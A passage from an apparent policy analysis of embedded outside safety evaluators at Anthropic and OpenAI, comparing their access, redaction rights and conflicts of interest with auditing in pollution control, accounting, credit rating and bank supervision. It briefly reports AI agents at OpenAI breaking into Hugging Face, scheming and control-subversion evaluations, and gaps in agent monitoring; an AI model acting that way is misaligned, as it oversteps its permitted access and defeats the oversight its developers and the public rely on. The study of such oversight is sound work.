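Readers can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The safety argument is serious, but withholding the causes also suits the company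 commercially, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

McCandlish said the project had begun well before the embedded evaluations. Under its terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the embedded team's agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, the newer agreement would probably not allow many of the November redactions.

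### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models deceive their developers and will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke attempts to do so, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

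METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was narrower than what METR proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's agent monitoring, but they still have to settle its scope. Earlier outside tests found gaps in that monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

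Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help find and fix problems during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomed all four agreements but thought Goodfire's looked much like contract work. He also pointed out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap, because that check is the core of monitoring. Transluce's follow-up may come closest to such a check, since OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform decisions about releasing models.

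OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, but sees OpenAI's silence about Altman's stronger pledge as a sign that the company is backing away from that pledge.

### Other developers

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord too, but the publicly known outside work at other developers is mostly narrower tests and pilots. METR lists past risk assessment pilots with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

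Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. On 9 July, Apollo reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims, than the comparison models. Two days later, agents at OpenAI, some running on that model, began breaking into Hugging Face. The breach doesn't disprove Apollo's finding, which only compared the model's risk with that of other models.

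### The terms compared

The first table covers money, other dealings between the parties, and the size of each project.

| Agreement | Who pays the evaluator? | Other dealings | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | A large commercial partnership | Staff numbers unclear; investment planned over five years |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, from donations | Free use of models; reviews of risk reports | Six people; end date unclear |
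| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear | An earlier pilot review | One chapter of a risk report |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Unclear | Earlier tests of models | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, from donations | Free use of models; the Hugging Face investigation | One training run; time unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks, then about eight more in 2027 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | Unclear |

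The second table covers what evaluators can see and what they can publish.

| Agreement | Access | What the company withholds | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Promised to be like an employee's, but more limited at first | Unclear | More limited than METR's |
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools and conversations with staff | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
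| Anthropic and SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Most matters outside that review | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, agent monitoring records and approved staff | Slack, and anything too sensitive or impractical to share | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Slack, and other training runs for now | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts |
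| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and some researchers | Slack | Transluce publishes, but not results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Slack | Goodfire shares some findings publicly |

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on evaluators' access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. By contrast, METR's November report drew partly on informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

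Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. OpenAI decides who is on the list, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so employees who aren't on the list can't raise concerns with Apollo in confidence. METR had better terms in this respect at Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact employees privately.

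Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager switched off some alerts for a weekend to meet a deadline. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has only the engineer's word for the reason, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

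There is a case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. But it is likely to most affect findings about pressure, authority and who overruled whom, which leave few traces in logs. These causes also had the least evidence after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic also had no standards to follow, but it had given METR more access a month earlier.

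### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after its president signed the White House accord. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies and is critical of OpenAI, said the company later repeated the charge without offering further evidence.

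In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak did his best to follow them.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

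Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's research.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without OpenAI's evidence. In Korbak's case, it depends partly on whether there were established procedures to break, as OpenAI maintains, or only rules that were still changing. A company that gives evaluators access has to enforce confidentiality, and evaluators would get less access if it didn't. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less.

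This could matter a great deal to evaluators. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of mentioning it in an interview. An evaluator then has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of hearing about it from at least one of them. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 41%. These numbers are invented, and frightened colleagues may well all stay silent together, which would lower the 41% further.

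The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements clarify this, but mostly by limiting whom evaluators can talk to. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

### Money and other ties

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out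 in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An unfavourable report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's business.

Anthropic partly agrees with its critics. It said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling services built around Claude.

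On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. Its fee may satisfy the condition on payment, which seems too lenient, because an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the client to renew the contract. (Accounting firms have long had this problem with the clients they audit.)

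METR has no comparable contract, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the concern about company funding, but only partly addresses the one about investors and personal connections. METR seems able to operate without the companies' money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

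METR depends on the goodwill of AI companies. They decide whether to let it in, and they give it free use of their models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company can also influence a report without redacting it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR (2026) disclosed that feedback from OpenAI had led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone, as well as corrections. Such edits may improve a report, but readers can't judge them without seeing the earlier draft.

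Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Apollo will now assess OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that in many cases evaluators need OpenAI's approval for each member of their teams. OpenAI could use this power to exclude people with conflicts of interest, but also people who ask awkward questions.

### Six people in a large company

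"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, because big banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes their conclusions.

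John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both reactions are reasonable, since six people can find important problems without being able to vouch for the whole company.

METR's November assessment gives a rough idea of what a team of six could cover. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, mainly studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten projects of that size, but a developer has hundreds of controls that someone ought to check. The team can use AI to read more, but it would run the same risk of error as the Hugging Face investigators did.

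Anthropic expects AI companies to work with several evaluators at once and is in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Accenture plans to invest at least $1 billion, so it could probably supply far more people than METR. It also has a much stronger commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

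## What happened when other industries outsourced their monitoring?

Like earlier outside checkers in other industries, Accenture would have a commercial reason to please its client. Factories, banks and listed companies have hired their own checkers for decades, and researchers have studied how those checkers behave. The best evidence comes from checks on factories' air and water pollution in western India.

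### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An outside auditor visited three times a year, took measurements, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

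Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a randomised trial that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before, and for the rest the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
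- Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept the old system, to check how honestly auditors reported pollution there. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

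The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. This makes sense, because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

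Duflo and colleagues made the first three changes together, so they can't tell how much each one helped. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer one the auditors and engineers might have begun to collude. Some false reporting continued after the reforms. 39% of the auditors' soot readings were in the suspicious range just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

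Someone else could check a plant's chimney reading by measuring again ten days later, but AI evaluators have no equivalent measurement. A second evaluator could repeat a hacking test or check again whether staff followed a procedure, though neither would show whether a model is safe overall. Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could shut plants down. No American regulator has a comparable power over frontier models, so an honest report on an AI company might change less.

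### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor has found a problem and is deciding whether to report it honestly or soften the report. Let *q* be the chance that an honest report loses the client, *V* the value of the contract, *d* the chance that someone catches a softened report, and *P* the penalty for it. An auditor who cares only about money reports the problem honestly if *q* × *V* is less than *d* × *P*.

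If an honest report carries a 30% chance of losing a $20 million contract, it costs $6 million on average. If a softened report carries a 5% chance of getting caught and the penalty is $50 million, it costs only $2.5 million on average. Honesty would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught rose above 12%, the penalty rose above $120 million, or the chance of losing the client fell below 12.5%.

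The Gujarat reforms changed all four terms:

| Reform | Term | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | *q*, the chance of losing the client | A plant could not dismiss its auditor or look for a more lenient one |
| Flat pay from a central fund | *V*, the contract's value | The plant had no fee to withhold |
| Surprise remeasurement | *d*, the chance of getting caught | Engineers checked one reading in five |
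| Bonuses for accuracy | *P*, the penalty | The least accurate auditors earned a third less per audit than the most accurate |

The higher fees probably also raised the penalty, because auditors had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. But higher fees alone would not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than making up the numbers, while average pay rose by only 21,000. A selfish auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings if there had been no remeasurements, and auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned at random.

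Proposals for AI often focus on some of these terms. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that leading developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. This would reduce the first two terms, much as random assignment and central pay did in Gujarat, but the plan includes nothing like the surprise remeasurements.

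*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This would increase both an auditor's chance of getting caught and the penalty. The two proposals would work better together than separately, for the same reason that the reforms in Gujarat did.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it could still lose its access, which may matter more to METR than a fee would.

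### Inspectors in global supply chains

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Clothing brands and other large companies rely on thousands of audits like this to learn how their suppliers treat workers.

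*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what leads these auditors to report more or fewer problems. It uses records from one of the world's largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory, so the results don't simply reflect which factories were worse to begin with. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

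Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained team member was associated with about 2% more reported violations. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more.

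Nobody in this study checked the auditors' findings by measuring again, so a longer list of violations could mean either that the auditors were better at detecting problems or that they recorded more trivial ones. The auditors weren't assigned at random, but the auditing company assigned them mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the strictest auditors systematically went to the worst sites.

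The effect of payment is surprisingly small compared with the results from Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had little opportunity to shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than making it pay for one. The two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure, but the possibility is worrying for AI because developers choose even the evaluators they don't pay.

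The study also gives some support for rotating evaluators, though the benefit was modest. Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending someone back to a familiar factory could make the audit quicker and cheaper. Familiarity probably matters more at an AI company, where a newcomer might need months to understand how the company trains and tests its models. Replacing one or two members of a team at a time would bring in new perspectives while keeping what the remaining members had learned.

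### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

The calculation above assumes that auditors know the truth and then decide whether to tell it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether taking someone's side also changes what people believe.

In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five accounting problems to which the rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Both groups had reasons to be strict, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

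In the second experiment, 56 volunteers each advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company. Afterwards they valued the company privately and received a bonus if they came close to the value set by a panel of experts. The panel's value was $14 million, while the sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. These private valuations did not differ significantly between advisers who received a fixed fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped for future business.

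The advisers knew their role might have influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, all the advisers received a fixed fee and still favoured their own side. Those who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

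These were short exercises about hypothetical companies, and most of the volunteers were not professionals. The groups were also small, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect of money. But the results fit what *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowing it.

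Money clearly mattered in Gujarat, perhaps because inventing a soot reading is a deliberate act. People can much more easily be biased without realizing it when they judge what a company is worth or whether a borderline test result is alarming. Evaluators at AI companies both take measurements and make judgments. Better incentives should make them less likely to skip a test, but may do little to change how they interpret the result.

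Even though Anthropic doesn't pay METR's embedded staff, they could therefore come to interpret ambiguous evidence as the Anthropic employees around them do. Evaluators can partly guard against this by recording their thresholds in advance, as developers should, and by asking a colleague who has never worked at the company for a second opinion, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

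Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using a network of partnerships to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so its external auditors were checking controls that their own colleagues reviewed as internal auditors.

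Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

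Koivula and Tlaie conclude that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. But if the firm weighed the financial risk, it misjudged it. Andersen took in about $9 billion a year and lost its business when its clients left. Even a 1% chance of losing one year's revenue would have cost $90 million on average, far more than Enron paid the firm in 2000.

The partner in charge of the Enron audit had different incentives from the firm, because that partner's career depended on Enron. The partner would bear most of the loss if Enron left, while the whole firm would share the penalty for a bad audit. Unintentional bias may also have played a part. An AI evaluator could reduce the incentive problem by keeping whoever manages the relationship with a developer from deciding what goes into the report.

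Few accounting firms now face a penalty on that scale. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine.

### Was the ban on combined audits right?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, barred external auditors from also doing a client's internal audit. The case for the ban is that an auditor doing both jobs has more fees to lose if it upsets the client, and ends up reviewing its own work. But it also learns more about the company, which may help it find more mistakes.

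*Internal audit outsourcing and the risk of misleading or fraudulent financial reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) compared these predictions using data on companies from before the ban. Companies that had outsourced internal audit to their external auditor had a lower risk of publishing misleading or fraudulent figures. On this evidence, the auditor's extra knowledge outweighed the conflict of interest.

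This is a useful but not decisive challenge to the ban. Companies chose whether to combine the two jobs, and the better-run ones may have been more willing to let their external auditor see everything. The ban's main purpose is also to prevent a few enormous failures, which a study of average risk may miss. If combining the jobs helped 99 companies slightly but allowed the hundredth to become another Enron, the ban could still be worthwhile even if the average looked good.

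The issue may come up with Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the firm's planned work includes evaluating Anthropic's models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing whether they behave as intended. If Anthropic relies on those tests when deciding whether to release a model, and Accenture then gives the public its opinion of Anthropic's testing, Accenture will be assessing its own work. Andersen at least had detailed accounting rules to apply, whereas AI evaluators must decide for themselves much of what counts as adequate.

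Prawitt and colleagues give a reason to want evaluators who know a company well, but an evaluator can get much of that knowledge without doing the company's work. METR's embedded team can do this at Anthropic, where Anthropic's own employees run the tests. This separation is worth keeping, even if METR sometimes learns about a problem later than the people running the tests.

### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

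Before the financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors. The banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate how safe the securities were, and many investors would buy only those with a high rating. If an agency hesitated to give the top rating, Scholl writes, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

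All four terms of the calculation favoured a generous rating. A bank could easily switch agencies, the business was lucrative, hardly anyone repeated the agencies' analysis, and the penalties came late. Standard & Poor's settled with the American authorities for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017. A delayed penalty deters less. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a $50 million penalty due in ten years is worth only about $23 million today, and the employee who softened the report may have left before it arrives.

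Some of the research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports this account. One study found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another compared two teams within a single agency, one that dealt with the banks and set the initial ratings and one that monitored the securities afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. So even within an outside checking firm, it may help to separate the people who win business from the people who make the judgments.

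AI developers also choose their evaluators, but they have less reason to look for a lenient one, because they can usually release a model without anyone's certificate. That would change if the law required a certificate for release, as it might under Amodei's proposal for licensed private testers. An evaluator known for speed and flexibility could then attract many clients. METR and similar groups also publish their reasoning as well as their conclusions, so other experts can dispute it unless the developer has redacted it.

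Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for an auditor, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to push AI auditors to improve their methods. In Gujarat, the accuracy bonuses gave auditors a reason to do better work without letting plants choose their auditors. A similar bonus for AI evaluators would have to reward things that someone else can check, such as how many planted flaws they find, so it could not easily reward good judgement about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

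### Examiners stationed inside banks

Clubic reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, reasoning that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Examiners stationed in a bank see internal documents, attend meetings and can question staff. They don't have to keep the bank as a client, since it can't dismiss them, but they can still be too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Employees told Beim that examiners had deferred too much to the banks and hadn't pressed them hard enough to fix problems. One employee had seen colleagues start to take a bank's side within three weeks.

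Beim's review relied on interviews with the New York Fed's own staff after the financial crisis, when many people had the benefit of hindsight. It can't show how often examiners let problems pass. But it is consistent with the experiments on bias, in which people adopted their client's view even when they had nothing to gain. Examiners also depend on the bank's employees for information, and a hostile examiner may get less of it. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, later released secret recordings that seemed to show similar deference. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

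More examiners don't necessarily solve the problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank made its London losses in 2012. The New York Fed had identified risks in the office responsible and had planned to examine it, but never did. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the supervisory team had lost a lot of knowledge through turnover. A company that rotates its evaluators to prevent capture would run the same risk.

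Like the examiners, METR has access to the company it monitors, deals with its staff every day and depends on their goodwill. But it has less legal power, because it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Boeing's in-house checkers had a regulator's authority but, unlike METR, worked for the company they were checking, which controlled their pay and careers.

In one respect, METR is better placed than a bank examiner. Examiners must keep most of what they learn confidential, so outsiders usually find out that an examiner was too lenient only after the bank gets into trouble. METR can publish its findings while Anthropic is still making its decisions, and other researchers can object if the findings seem too lenient.

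## Can outside monitoring replace internal separation of duties?

Whether outsiders can replace separate teams inside a company depends on which duty they would take over. METR's team at Anthropic can read internal documents, question employees and publish what it finds, but it can't refuse an engineer's request to give a model internet access.

### Duty by duty

The seven main duties in a developer's safety work need five separate groups of people. The table covers those duties and the related tasks of stopping a run and repairing deficiencies.

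| Duty | Can an outsider do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | No | This is the work that needs checking |
| Setting risk thresholds | In part | An outsider can propose a limit, but the company has to adopt it |
| Testing the model | In part | Outsiders know less about the model and often see less of it |
| Running agent monitoring | In part | Outsiders can test the system, but someone has to answer alerts within minutes |
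| Approving use | No | It takes constant availability and authority over staff |
| Stopping a run | No | It takes authority and a decision within minutes |
| Investigating incidents | Yes, with enough access | The work takes weeks and gains from distance |
| Repairing deficiencies | No, but an outsider can retest the repair | Only the company can change its own systems |
| Auditing the whole | Yes, with enough access | The work is periodic and needs no power over staff |

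The invented company opens about 200,000 sessions with tools each quarter, or roughly 3,000 every working day. If six outsiders approved them all by hand, they would have less than a minute for each. Software can handle the routine cases, but exceptions still have to be decided by someone who understands the request and has the authority to refuse it.

Stopping a run requires even faster decisions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff (8,760 hours a year divided by the roughly 1,840 that each person works). METR's six people at Anthropic could cover that one position, but they would have almost no time for other work.

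A larger contractor could solve the staffing problem, as security firms do when they watch other companies' networks around the clock. But the contractor would in effect be another internal team. It could stop a run only with the developer's authorisation, which the developer could withdraw after one expensive false alarm. Because the contractor would be operating a safeguard, somebody else would also have to audit it.

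Testing is harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes several things an outsider can do. Repeating the company's own tests often reveals mistakes in how they were run, but it requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing power. Reviewing the design of the tests is most useful early, while the company can still change them, but it can't catch mistakes made in running them. Outsiders can also apply their own methods, which is the best way to find dangers the company never thought of. However, Brundage and colleagues warn that short outside audits can miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to draw out. The company's own staff have had months to learn how to prompt the model that way.

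Outside testing can also lead to misunderstandings between the developer and the tester, like the one that left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, conditions for stopping a test, and whom to notify when something goes wrong.

Investigations suit outsiders better. In aviation, government investigators routinely lead them, with technical help from the manufacturer. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was incomplete mainly because the agreement with OpenAI left out so many questions, and a better agreement could include them. The volume of evidence is a harder problem to solve. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents used for analysis produced work that was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".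 Employees would have just as many records to analyze, but they would at least know where to start.

A developer that hands investigations to one outside organisation and audits to another still needs three separate internal groups: one to train models, one to test them and run agent monitoring, and one to approve their use. Outsourcing can therefore reduce the number of internal groups from five to three.

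### Should internal audit be in-house, co-sourced or outsourced?

A developer that outsources its audits still has to decide how much of the work to hand over. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements. In an in-house function, employees work under a head of internal audit. In a co-sourced function, the internal head keeps control of the plan and methods but brings in outside specialists for particular audits. In a fully outsourced function, an outside firm supplies nearly all the staff, and the company keeps only a coordinator.

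They rate the risks of each arrangement roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Weak independence or credibility | Missing expertise | Leaked secrets | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know how the company really works and can follow a repair for months. They also use the company's own secure computers, so no secrets have to leave. But outsiders may dismiss their reports because the company is assessing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies do things, but it knows less about the developer's systems and may struggle to tell whether a control works in practice. If the firm also sells consulting or software to the developer, it has a conflict of interest.

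A company can change how much of its monitoring it outsources as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced internal audit completely in 2018, later shared it with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that a frontier developer gets the most flexibility from co-sourcing, in which an internal head of audit can direct outside specialists. The head could read the most sensitive material personally and give the specialists verified answers about it. Co-sourcing is probably the right choice for most developers, but the researchers' ratings are judgements and seem slightly too favourable to it. They warn that it can leave people unsure who is responsible for a finding or for following up on the repair, yet they rate its cost risk as low. Specialists who rely on the head's answers will repeat the head's mistakes. And if the chief executive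 can dismiss the head, the specialists' reputation may mostly make a weak audit function look strong.

Surveys cited in the same paper found that people trust assurance more when it comes from outside the company. That trust helps a company's reputation, but it doesn't show that outside auditors find more problems.

### What an auditor has to take on trust

The statement "an independent auditor found no serious problems" could describe a three-week audit of one model or a three-year audit with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer.

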